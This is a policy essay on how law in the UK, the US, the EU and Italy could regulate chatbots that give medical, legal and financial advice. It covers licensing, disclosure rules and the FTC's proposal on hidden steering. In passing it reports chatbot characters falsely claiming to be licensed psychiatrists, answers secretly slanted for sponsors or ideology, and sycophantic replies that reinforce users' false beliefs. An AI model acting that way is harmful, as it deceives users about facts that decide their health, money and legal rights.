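Doctors, lawyers and many financial advisers owe their clients loyalty as well as competence. They must put the client's interests before their own and must not profit from the relationship unless the client knows and agrees. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor had profited from shares by using information he gained while acting for a family trust. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ordered him to hand over the profit, even though he had acted honestly and the trust had made money too.

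A rule that does not require proof of loss suits credence goods well. In the pension example, the deployer earned a commission for recommending one investment firm. The woman might never be able to show that another firm would have served her better, but under a duty of loyalty she would only need to show that the deployer had hidden the commission. British regulators have gone further with human advisers, banning investment firms since the end of 2012 from paying commission to advisers who recommend their products to ordinary savers.

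Professional duties also limit flattery. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to give candid advice, including advice the client does not want to hear. A reply that praised the woman's plan and mentioned the tax only in the last line would not meet that standard.

It is much less clear that a chatbot's provider owes anyone a duty of loyalty. This duty usually arises when one person undertakes to act for another, and providers' terms of service avoid promising to do so. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders did not owe this duty, because they were selling cars for their own benefit. A provider that funds a free chatbot with advertising could argue that it also acts for its own benefit, so a legislature would probably have to create the duty.

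Enforcing professional rules would be a separate problem. In a law review article on AI and agency law (the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf), Kolt (2026) discusses the limits of three standard tools: incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring is especially weak here because users cannot see a chatbot's hidden instructions. If a slant arose in training without anyone ordering it, there may be no conflict of interest to disclose.

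### Four scenarios under English law

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the law firm AWO examined how well existing law protects people in England and Wales. Their report, *The Regulation of Delegation*, came out in December 2025. It covers "Advanced AI Assistants", chatbots that adapt to the user and take on roles such as therapist or lawyer. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, describes the four scenarios they used:

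- A wellbeing assistant misses signs that a user's mental health is getting worse and does not direct the user to professional help.
- A personal assistant makes purchases and investments that are not in the user's financial interest.
- A legal centre's assistant gives people on legal aid wrong advice about housing or benefits claims.
- A companion chatbot gradually moves its user towards more intolerant political views.

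Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* reports that the analysis covered data protection, consumer protection, contract and human rights law, as well as sector-specific rules such as those for finance. The analysis found serious gaps in all four scenarios. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes its conclusion that the law offers "no meaningful protection".

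Stronger rules apply only above a threshold, so a chatbot that a company markets for "wellbeing" probably escapes the rules for medical devices. Evidence is also hard to get, because data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an explanation of what the assistant did in their case. Users may also have to show that the developer fell below a standard of care that nobody has yet defined, and a court may hold their overreliance against them. Some harms, such as a shift in political opinions, do not fit any established legal claim.

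Other lawyers are more optimistic. According to an expert statement reported in the Law Gazette, there is "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not cover harm caused by AI, although no court appears to have applied it that way. Both conclusions can be true, because a claim can exist in principle and still be too hard for an ordinary user to prove. The four scenarios are hypothetical, so they can show where a claim would be difficult but not how often people need one.

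### The gap in legal services

In June 2026 the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, published a more detailed study of one profession, *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech*. Researchers collected 234 documents, from 70 organisations, that might apply to AI legal tools for the public. Only 160 contained anything relevant to the review's themes. Of all 234, 135 (58%) were non-binding guidance and only 18 (8%) were binding regulation. These figures give every document equal weight, although one statute can matter more than a hundred guidelines.

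More importantly, the review found that existing standards assume a lawyer stands between the AI and the client. The researchers call the result a "gatekeeper gap". A solicitor who uses a chatbot still owes duties to the client, but someone who asks the chatbot directly has no such protection. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, cannot take complaints about unregulated AI tools. No standard requires these tools to make clear that professional insurance does not cover their answers. The standards also give little guidance on how a tool should recognise vulnerable users and when it should send people to a human adviser.

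Part of this gap is older than AI. In England and Wales, only certain "reserved" activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorisation. Anyone may give legal advice, so a tenant who pays an unregulated human adviser cannot go to the Legal Ombudsman either. Applying the same rules to chatbots as to people would therefore change little, and to close the gap Parliament would have to set stricter rules for chatbots than for unlicensed people. The best reason for doing so is that a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to thousands of people, while an unregulated adviser may mislead a few dozen clients.

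### Claiming a licence and doing licensed work

American states license more activities, including legal advice, and their licensing laws typically forbid outsiders both to claim a licence and to do the licensed work. Regulators can more easily act against false claims than against unlicensed work. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, after a character called Emilie told a state investigator that it was a psychiatrist and gave an invalid licence number. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on the state's medical licensing law, under which the state does not have to prove that anyone was injured. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* that when a reporter then tested other popular companion and role-playing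 chatbots, characters on five more sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers, though the reporter had sometimes set up the doctor character himself.

Since January 2026, California has also barred AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a health care licence. Such rules are easy to enforce because an investigator can ask the chatbot about its licence and look up any number it gives. They would not have helped the person who asked about paracetamol, since that chatbot never claimed to be a pharmacist.

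Rules about the work itself reach further, and states have mostly applied them to therapy. In *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, Ruder (2026) counted seven bans by November. The table also includes Utah, which allows these chatbots under conditions. The dates for the 2026 laws come from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

| State | Main rule | In force from |
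|---|---|---|
| Utah | Therapy chatbots must disclose that they are AI, label advertisements and protect users' data | May 2025 |
| Nevada | No AI that provides mental health care or claims to | July 2025 |
| Illinois | No AI therapy conversations or independent treatment decisions | August 2025 |
| Vermont | No AI that delivers mental health services independently | 17 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | No AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 |
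| Maine | No AI therapy without a licensed professional | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | No AI therapy chatbots, and limits on how therapists use AI | 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | 1 January 2027 |

Tennessee's law covers only what an AI system claims to be, so it is narrower than a ban. Illinois can fine violators up to $10,000 and Nevada up to $15,000, but Lopopolo (2026) notes in *U.S. states are all over the map* that Illinois exempts apps sold purely as self-help. A company may therefore be able to avoid Illinois's ban by selling its app as self-help.

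*Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) finds gaps in both Illinois's and Utah's approaches. Illinois mainly regulates clinicians, so a patient can leave the clinic and talk to an unregulated chatbot. Its law also restricts psychologists but not psychiatrists, and makes no exception for AI tools that the federal government has approved as medical devices. Utah regulates the chatbot but does not assess whether its replies are clinically sound. It gives companies that file a safety policy a defence against claims of unlicensed practice, but they can meet the policy's requirements with little input from clinicians. The federal government may challenge some of these state laws, because an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to contest state AI rules that conflict with federal policy.

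New York's proposed law, *Senate Bill S7263A* (New York State Senate, 2025), is much broader and covers many professions, including medicine, pharmacy, nursing and engineering. The version described in Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* would bar a chatbot from giving a "substantive" answer that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Users could sue for their actual losses, and a notice that the chatbot is not human would be no defence. Dechert (2026) adds that they could recover legal costs if the violation was wilful.

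The bill would make whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot responsible, but not a developer that only licenses its model to others. OpenAI would be responsible for ChatGPT, while a small pharmacy website that used OpenAI's model would be responsible for its own chatbot, even if it could not correct the model. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill covers far more than impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. Like other liability rules, the bill would do little about errors that nobody notices.

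The bill is not law. The Senate amended it on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, the last step recorded in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). Unless both houses pass it before the two-year session closes at the end of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, users have begun to sue under older laws. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment.

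### When a health chatbot is a medical device

Health regulators can also regulate the product instead of the adviser. In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the maker's intent largely by what the maker says about the product. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Patients usually cannot do this, and the exemption does not cover software that advises them directly.

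General-purpose chatbots have largely stayed outside the medical device rules because their providers disclaim a medical purpose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it described the service as support for medical care and not as a tool for diagnosis or treatment. British law also depends on the maker's intended purpose. Software is a medical device if it meets the definition in regulations from 2002, according to a UK government call for evidence. In February 2026, the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on how makers of medical AI should define that purpose, which it describes in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* (2026).

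Perversely, a company that builds a paracetamol calculator and markets it for medical use may need clinical evidence before selling it, while a general-purpose chatbot can answer the same dosing questions without any. Regulators could judge a product's purpose by how people use it rather than how it is marketed, but a general-purpose chatbot would then be at least partly a medical device.

### Where guidance becomes financial advice

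UK financial regulation has a similar boundary between advice and guidance. A firm generally gives regulated advice when it recommends a particular investment to a person based on their circumstances. Explaining the options without recommending one is guidance, which carries fewer duties. Since April 2026, authorised firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", which is suggestions designed for groups of people in similar situations.

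A chatbot can move from guidance to advice within a single conversation. It is giving guidance when it tells the woman how the tax authority would treat her withdrawal, but if it then tells her to put the money in a named fund because she is 58 and cautious, it is probably giving advice, even if the provider denies this in the small print.

In the United States, people who are paid for advice about securities generally have to register as investment advisers, and they owe their clients a duty of loyalty. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter was exempt because every subscriber received the same impersonal advice. The provider of a chatbot that writes each answer for one reader would find it harder to rely on that exemption, though a provider that charges nothing could argue that it is not paid for the advice.

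### People who cannot afford a professional

The main objection to professional rules is that they may leave people without help. According to the Legal Services Board (2026), about 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem receive no professional support. Aldhalimi reports that about 40% of American adolescents who need mental health care get no treatment. In a survey that Aldhalimi cites, 13% of 1,058 adolescents and young adults had asked generative AI for mental health advice, and 93% of those had found it helpful. The 93% figure is weak evidence of quality, because users often cannot judge such advice even after receiving it, but the survey does show demand for it.

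A simple calculation shows when a ban would leave users better off. Let $v_p$ be the average value of a professional's help after the fee, $v_c$ the average value of the chatbot's answer, and $r$ the share of users who would see a professional if the chatbot refused. Users gain from a ban only if

$$r \times v_p > v_c.$$

If a lawyer's help is worth £400 to a tenant and the chatbot's answer is worth £100, a ban helps on average only if more than a quarter of users would go to a lawyer instead. Even then, users who could not afford a lawyer would be worse off. If the chatbot's answers do more harm than good, their value $v_c$ is negative and a ban helps whatever people do next. Whether a ban helps therefore depends largely on how accurate chatbots are in each field, which a later section examines.

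Professions also have an interest in keeping competitors out. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, amounted to unlicensed legal practice. Within months, the state legislature changed the law to allow such software if it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer.

Supporters of professional rules can reply that duties need not mean a ban. The Legal Services Board's review raises the possibility of expectations that vary by use and risk. A regulator might require only accurate sources from a chatbot that explains what an eviction notice is, but competence and loyalty from one that tells a tenant how to respond. The review also suggests basing the distinction on whether users are likely to rely on an answer when making a decision, rather than on the provider's label of "information only". This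 test would be harder to evade, but people rely on chatbots for so many decisions that the stricter duties could apply almost everywhere.

Regulators could also require chatbots to refer users to human help. New York already requires companion chatbots to direct users who show signs of self-harm to crisis services. Such help need not be expensive. The woman with the pension could get free guidance from Pension Wise, a government-backed service for people over 50. But a chatbot that ends every answer with "see a professional" gives users no more information than a general warning. A regulator could test chatbots on cases that need a professional and cases that don't, and count the missed and needless referrals.

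Supervised trials let a regulator collect evidence before it decides how strict to be. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a UK scheme for medical AI, and the UK's financial regulator runs live tests of AI with firms, according to Ashurst. The Legal Services Board has joined a similar government scheme for legal tools, according to its announcement, *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*. Such a trial could include enough graded answers to estimate a tool's error rate. The estimate would soon go out of date if the provider changed the model, so the regulator would have to say in advance which changes require a new test, as medical device regulators already do.

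Garfield, a British law firm that uses a language model to help people recover unpaid debts, has accepted the full set of professional duties. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised it in May 2025. Its letters start at £2, according to Saunders' *Is AI a match for human legal advice*, and it handles claims of up to £10,000. Named solicitors remain responsible for what the system produces, the firm must carry insurance, and the system does not propose case law, where the risk of invention is high. Garfield shows that a firm can meet professional duties at a low price when the task is narrow. A chatbot that answers any legal question would be much harder to supervise so cheaply. Legal Futures' *LSB exposes "expectation-reality gap" with legal AI* reports a tension between keeping such tools affordable and meeting the public's demands for accuracy and human oversight.

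### Answers outside any profession

Professional rules apply only where a profession exists. Nobody needs a licence to explain a tax cut or compare two candidates, so the slant in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion would break no professional duty. Smakman reports that in October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to use chatbots to decide how to vote because the advice was "unreliable and clearly biased". There was no licence for the authority to suspend, and creating one would be dangerous because a government that licensed political advice could silence its critics.

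Professional rules would also leave out much everyday advice about shopping, travel or history, where a chatbot may favour a sponsor or repeat planted content. Even in medicine, they cover planted content only indirectly. A duty of competence could require the deployer of a health chatbot to screen the pages it searches, but the people who publish false medical pages are usually not professionals, so medical boards have no power over them.

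## The view that providers should disclose errors and hidden steering

Disclosure rules can cover subjects that no profession regulates, including politics. A government can make a provider publish its chatbot's hidden instructions and still leave the provider free to choose them. If users are at a disadvantage because the provider knows more than they do, the mildest remedy is to make the provider share what it knows.

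A provider can find out how often its chatbot gets pension questions wrong, and it knows which instructions it has written and which advertisers pay it. If it disclosed this information, users could decide which answers to check, and regulators could decide where to intervene. Outside testers could look for faults that the provider missed or kept quiet about.

One economic argument is that disclosure may not require a law. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that sellers who can cheaply prove their quality will do so voluntarily. Suppose three chatbots get 2%, 5% and 10% of pension questions wrong, and users know only the average of 5.7%. The best provider gains by publishing its rate. Users then expect an error rate of 7.5% from each of the other two, so the one with 5% publishes too, and users can infer that the third provider's rate is 10%.

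The argument depends on users being able to trust and compare providers' figures, and to draw conclusions when a provider publishes none. But providers choose their own tests, and few users would notice that a company had published nothing about pensions. A disclosure law can require every provider to measure the same thing in the same way.

### Warnings about errors in Italy

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. In 2025 it opened cases against China's DeepSeek, France's Mistral and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several companies' chatbots. It suspected all three of failing to tell consumers clearly that answers might be false. According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, DeepSeek had displayed only a short notice, not translated into Italian, that replies came from AI and were "for reference only".

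The AGCM relied on the law against unfair commercial practices, which forbids businesses from omitting information that consumers need to make an informed commercial decision. Most people use these chatbots for free, but the authority reasoned that choosing to use one is still a commercial decision (PPC Land, 2026). This reasoning has some precedent, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that even entering a shop can count as such a decision. The Italian rules implement an EU directive, so authorities in other member states could use the same theory.

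None of the cases tested it. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed all three without finding an infringement, after the companies offered commitments that it made binding. It imposed no fines, but a company that breaks its commitments risks a fine of €10,000 to €10 million. Each company promised a permanent warning in Italian next to the chat box:

| Provider | Case opened | Authority accepted commitments | Warning, in English translation |
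|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 April 2025 | 16 December 2025 | "AI-generated content. Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies" |
| Mistral | 3 June 2025 | 17 February 2026 | "Le Chat may make errors. Check the responses. Learn more" |
| NOVA AI | 30 May 2025 | 21 April 2026 | "AI responses may not be accurate. Make sure to verify the information is correct" |

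Mistral's mobile app has less room, so its warning is shorter: "Possible errors in responses. Learn more". DeepSeek also agreed to put a second warning inside answers on medical, legal and financial subjects: "This response is AI-generated. Check its accuracy". NOVA AI had left users unsure whether it combined the answers of several chatbots or merely passed them on, and it agreed to make clear that it passes them on.

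DeepSeek's only promise beyond disclosure was to invest in reducing hallucinations. It would filter its training text more carefully, train the model further on specialised questions and answers, and prioritise authoritative sources when the chatbot looks things up. But PPC Land notes that DeepSeek only has to report that it has taken these measures, not show that its error rate has fallen. The authority could have asked for the error rate, and users and testers would have learned much more from it than they do from the banner.

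The cases also led to a dispute between two Italian regulators. The communications authority, AGCom, declined to give an opinion because it considered the chatbots a kind of search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which it enforces in Italy. The AGCM replied that a chatbot writes its own answer, often without searching the web, and that the DSA leaves consumer law in force anyway. The European Commission has since designated ChatGPT a search engine because of its search function, which gives some support to AGCom's view, but the AGCM's argument about consumer law holds even if chatbots are search engines.

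Warnings like these can also help providers in court. Mistral agreed to add to its terms that users must not treat its output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. The judges in Georgia and Hangzhou counted similar warnings in the provider's favour. A regulator who asks for more warnings may therefore make it harder for users to win compensation.

### Warnings that separate good answers from bad

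A selective warning, unlike a permanent banner, can help users choose which answers to check. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, acting on a wrong answer costs £50, and a check costs £10 and always finds the error. Checking is worth the £10 only if the chance of an error is above 20%, so a banner that accurately stated a 10% chance would give users no reason to check anything.

Now suppose that the provider's system can partly tell when it is guessing, and puts a warning on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The chance that an answer with a warning is wrong is

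$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 40\%.$$

The chance that an answer without a warning is wrong is $0.04/0.85$, or about 5%. Users should then check the answers with warnings and accept the rest. Over 1,000 answers, checking the 150 with warnings would cost £1,500 and prevent £3,000 in losses, while checking all of them would cost £10,000 and prevent £5,000.

DeepSeek's second warning is slightly selective, since it marks subjects where errors are harmful. Within those subjects, it still appears on both right and wrong answers. Selective warnings are useful only if people act on them, which a later section examines.

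### Labels on advertising

Most countries already require businesses to identify their advertising, and most of these rules are older than chatbots. EU consumer law forbids a business to hide the commercial purpose of a message. Since 2022 it has also required companies that show search results to disclose clearly which ones are advertisements and which rank higher because somebody paid. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told search engines in 2002 and 2013 to distinguish paid results from others. Chinese rules from 2023 require the word "advertisement" on results whose rank depends on payment.

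These rules fit a chatbot well when the advertisement is separate from the answer. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and promised to label them and keep them apart from the answers. The rules are harder to apply when payment affects the answer itself. If a sponsor pays for a chatbot to recommend its painkiller six times in ten instead of five, there is no separate advertisement to label. The general ban on hiding a commercial purpose should still apply, and the provider could comply by stating beside each recommendation that the manufacturer pays for placement.

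Users cannot tell when a disclosure of hidden steering is missing, and an outside tester would need hundreds of answers to detect the steering. An inspector who could read the provider's contracts and hidden instructions might find it in an afternoon. Regulators therefore need access to company records to enforce labelling rules for chatbots.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated even more than those who did not, and the people they advised failed to discount the advice enough. A provider might likewise feel free to push a sponsor's product harder once it has disclosed the sponsorship. This is a reason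 to ban some payments, as British regulators did with commissions for investment advisers.

### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

The Italian authority dealt with unintended errors, while the FTC has proposed to treat hidden steering as deception. The proposal grew out of an attempt to limit state laws on AI. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a single national framework for AI in place of differing state rules. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The deadline passed in March without a statement, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty 2026). On 1 July the commission voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" and invited comments until the end of the month (FTC 2026).

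The proposal applies a test that the FTC has used since 1983. Under this test, a company deceives consumers if its claims, omissions or practices are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision.

The FTC cites marketing slogans, such as xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion" for Grok, as evidence that the whole industry has promised, openly or by implication, to aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, disputes this in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). He argues that consumers do not take such slogans literally, and that if the commission thinks they do, its own rules require it to have evidence, such as a survey, for each company's claims.

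The FTC then argues that a secret aim would mislead reasonable consumers, because they trust chatbots to give the best answers they can. Its main evidence is a figure from research by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that users accept answers without checking more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that the figure shows users rely on the answers, but not what they believe about a model's training. They might expect a model to balance accuracy, safety and tone. In a passage quoted in IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, the FTC accepts that users may expect a chatbot to weigh accuracy against brevity and clarity. It must therefore explain which undisclosed aims would mislead them.

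The FTC presumes that the hidden aim matters to consumers. Sayyed thinks that the agency could probably prove this in many cases, but that its 1983 policy calls for special caution when the claim is only implied. The same policy advises the FTC to hold back when a product is cheap, bought often and easy to evaluate, since a seller who cheats will lose customers. Many chatbots are cheap and used often, but Sayyed accepts that some answers are harder to evaluate than others. This reason for holding back largely doesn't apply to answers about drug doses and pension rules, because they are hard for users to evaluate.

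### What the theory would and would not cover

The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains its model to distort factual answers to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". The company's motive would make no difference. Hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology would not count as deception, and neither would blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. But Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that a company that exaggerated how rarely its chatbot makes mistakes could still be deceiving people.

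Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised a former FTC chair, stresses that the theory concerns what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. A company may build a left-wing chatbot as long as it does not lead people to expect a neutral one. The same reasoning would apply to a right-wing chatbot or one with a commercial bias. If users reasonably expect product recommendations to serve their interests alone, a provider that favours paying partners must disclose this. The deployer that hid its commission from the woman with the pension would be easier to pursue than most developers accused of ideological bias, because regulators could prove the steering with a contract.

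The instruction that tilted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion is a harder case. xAI advertises Grok as truth-seeking, but X had published the instruction, so the steering was not secret in the ordinary sense. How to judge the case would depend on whether typical users knew about the steering.

The theory is also hard to apply to slants that nobody chose, like those Pradhan and colleagues found, because the FTC's proposal targets deliberate design. It is unclear how the proposal would apply to a provider that discovered such a slant, left it in place and told nobody. If only deliberate steering counted, providers would have some reason not to look for unintended slants.

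### How prominent a disclosure must be

A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but the FTC sets a high standard. The disclosure has to change what users expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and neither would a single notice that later marketing contradicts. The further a chatbot departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) compares this requirement with the FTC's rules for paid influencers, whose followers must be able to notice that a post is an advertisement.

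In practice, this could lead to permanent notices much like the Italian ones. But a notice about a specific aim can be far more useful than a general warning. The woman with the pension would know which sentence to distrust if she read "We earn a commission if you invest with this firm," but she would learn almost nothing from "Our model balances several objectives." Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) finds that the proposal does not settle whether a company could simply state that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination law, a disclosure that falls between these two.

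### The dispute over state laws

That case matters because the executive order singled out Colorado. The state's original AI law required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, including rules that look neutral but leave a protected group worse off. Colorado repealed it in May 2026 and passed a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC argues that even the new law could lead a developer to distort accurate outputs, for example in hiring or lending, because it might be liable for its customers' discrimination. Federal law would then override, or "preempt", the state law, since no state can require a company to deceive its customers.

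This argument is weak because Colorado does not forbid companies from disclosing what they have changed. Sayyed and Moriarty both point out that a company could change its model to comply with state law and tell users it had done so, which by the FTC's own account would prevent any deception. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs Congress's goals, but Moriarty recalls that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this kind of preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Courts decide whether federal law overrides a state law, and Sayyed argues that a non-binding policy statement cannot do so. The attorneys general of 20 states, including Colorado, and the District of Columbia filed a separate joint comment, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026).

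The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, rejects the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Its objection is strongest where past decisions were unfair. A hiring model trained on the choices of managers who underrated women will underrate women too, and correcting for this makes it better at predicting how well people do the job. In other cases the correction may reduce accuracy somewhat, so a regulator would have to examine the particular system.

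### Accuracy, politics and free speech

The FTC does not define accuracy. A definition is hardly necessary for a drug dose, but for advice about a marriage or a judgement on a disputed period of history, there may be several good answers and no way to prove that a company suppressed the best one. Sayyed would limit the theory to claims that somebody can verify, such as whether the chatbot consulted the sources it names or kept to a restriction that its provider announced. The theory would still cover hidden commissions, because whether a company receives them is a question of fact.

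Critics also object to the FTC's choice of examples. It warns about "left-wing ideology" and efforts to promote equity, but exempts some undisclosed safety refusals without asking whether users expect them. Sayyed thinks the principle should apply to all undisclosed aims, whatever their politics. A user whose request is refused under a hidden safety rule also doesn't get what they asked for. The FTC could reply that users expect a chatbot to refuse some requests, but it would need evidence of this too. It also cites only a single news report about one employee's remarks to support its claim that companies train models to distort facts.

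This selectivity adds to the constitutional doubts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, object to the proposal on free speech grounds, as does Sayyed in part. American courts allow the government to require commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. "This answer contains paid placements" would probably qualify, but a rule that made a company describe its own safety policy as ideology probably would not. The next section covers the wider free speech argument.

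The official record still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and the agency does not seem to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would create no new duty. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as the least binding form of agency guidance. The ban on deception already applies to chatbots, so the FTC could bring a case over a hidden commission without the statement.

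### What the attorneys general asked for

State officials have asked for much more than notices to users. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to the leading chatbot companies about sycophantic and "delusional" outputs, such as replies that encourage a user's false beliefs. They called these outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate people, and warned that the outputs might break existing state laws, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild.

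The attorneys general wanted companies to test models for these faults before release and publish the results. They asked for independent audits that state and federal regulators could review, and asked companies to let academics and civil society groups examine models before release without fear of retaliation. They also wanted companies to report incidents, publish how quickly they detect and respond to them, and notify users who had received harmful replies.

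The letter has no legal force of its own, but its signatories can sue. The companies do not seem to have answered it publicly in detail. OpenAI had already published estimates in October 2025 of how many users show signs of psychosis or self-harm and how often its chatbot responds as the company wants. Three former federal officials criticised these estimates the next month in a paper for Georgetown Law (2025), which also proposed most of the measures that later appeared in the letter. OpenAI had chosen the categories itself, did not explain its method in detail and warned that later figures might not be comparable. A company that reports this way can change its definitions whenever the numbers look bad.

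Notifying users is the most unusual of these demands, and it suits credence goods particularly well. If a provider discovers that its chatbot has been misstating the rules of a pension scheme, it could search its stored conversations and write to everyone who received the wrong rule. A woman who had overpaid tax as a result would learn of the mistake, perhaps in time to correct it. The Georgetown paper models this demand on the notice that the period-tracking app Flo had to send after sharing users' health data.

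Notices would also make liability more effective, because victims would trace more harms to the provider. That gives providers a reason to resist notices. Users would lose some privacy, because the provider would have to keep and search conversations about health, debts and legal trouble. One compromise would be to let users choose whether the provider keeps their conversations for this purpose.

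### Transparency reports

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a more regular form of disclosure. They argued that chatbot providers should publish reports on harmful outputs, as social media companies do on harmful posts. They observed that nobody outside the companies knew how often people asked chatbots for medical or legal advice, or how often the answers were wrong.

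For each kind of harm, the company would report how it defines and detects the harm, how often users encountered it, what countermeasures it uses and how well they work. If the harm involved a breach of the terms of service, such as using the chatbot to write disinformation, the company would also have to show how it enforces those terms. Laboratory tests cannot replace these reports, because such tests do not show what people ask in practice.

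The company would not need to read every conversation. To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, it needs a random sample of about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

answers. If around 5% of medical answers are wrong and the report should be accurate to within one percentage point, $n$ is about 1,825. A pharmacist who spent 15 minutes on each answer would finish in about 12 weeks. Covering ten subjects in five languages would take 50 such samples, which a large provider could afford.

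Rare harms need a different method. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations contain a false accusation against a real person. A random sample of 1,825 would include about two of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using AI to select conversations that might be relevant and having people judge those. If a program selected 20,000 conversations that included 900 of the accusations, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 90. But the program would have missed the other 100 accusations, and nobody would know unless reviewers also searched among the remaining 980,000 conversations. If a report counts only the harms that the company's software finds, the total can therefore fall because the software has become worse at finding them.

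The two researchers expected companies to object to the cost of experts, the damage to their reputation and the loss of commercially useful data. They answered that companies already employ people to rate outputs, that the reports are meant to reveal poor performance, and that better information would help a market with too few competitors. Reputation remains a practical problem, because a company that measures its errors honestly may appear worse than one that hardly looks for them. Regulators could reduce this problem by prescribing the definitions and the sampling method and having an independent auditor draw the sample.

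Testers need details such as a chatbot's instructions, not only totals. The audit of Grok's explanations, for example, depended on instructions that X had published. But if a provider published all its instructions, people who plant content could study them to get past its filters. The provider could instead show the sensitive parts only to approved testers.

### Which of these demands are law

Several laws contain parts of these proposals, though few were written to address ordinary wrong answers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish transparency reports that describe a model's intended uses and the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks. The reports need not include how often a model's medical or legal answers are wrong.

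| Demand | Where it is law |
|---|---|
| Permanent warning that answers may be wrong | Italy, for the three companies that promised one |
| Labels on paid content | The EU, the United States and China, under general rules on advertising |
| Disclosure of other hidden aims | No specific rule; general bans on deception may apply |
| Tests before release | The EU, for systemic risks of the largest models; China, for services that could sway public opinion |
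| Independent audits | The EU, for very large platforms and search engines, including ChatGPT's search |
| Incident reports to a regulator | The EU and California, for severe incidents at the largest developers |
| Notice to users who received bad answers | Apparently nowhere |
| Regular public figures on wrong answers | Apparently nowhere |

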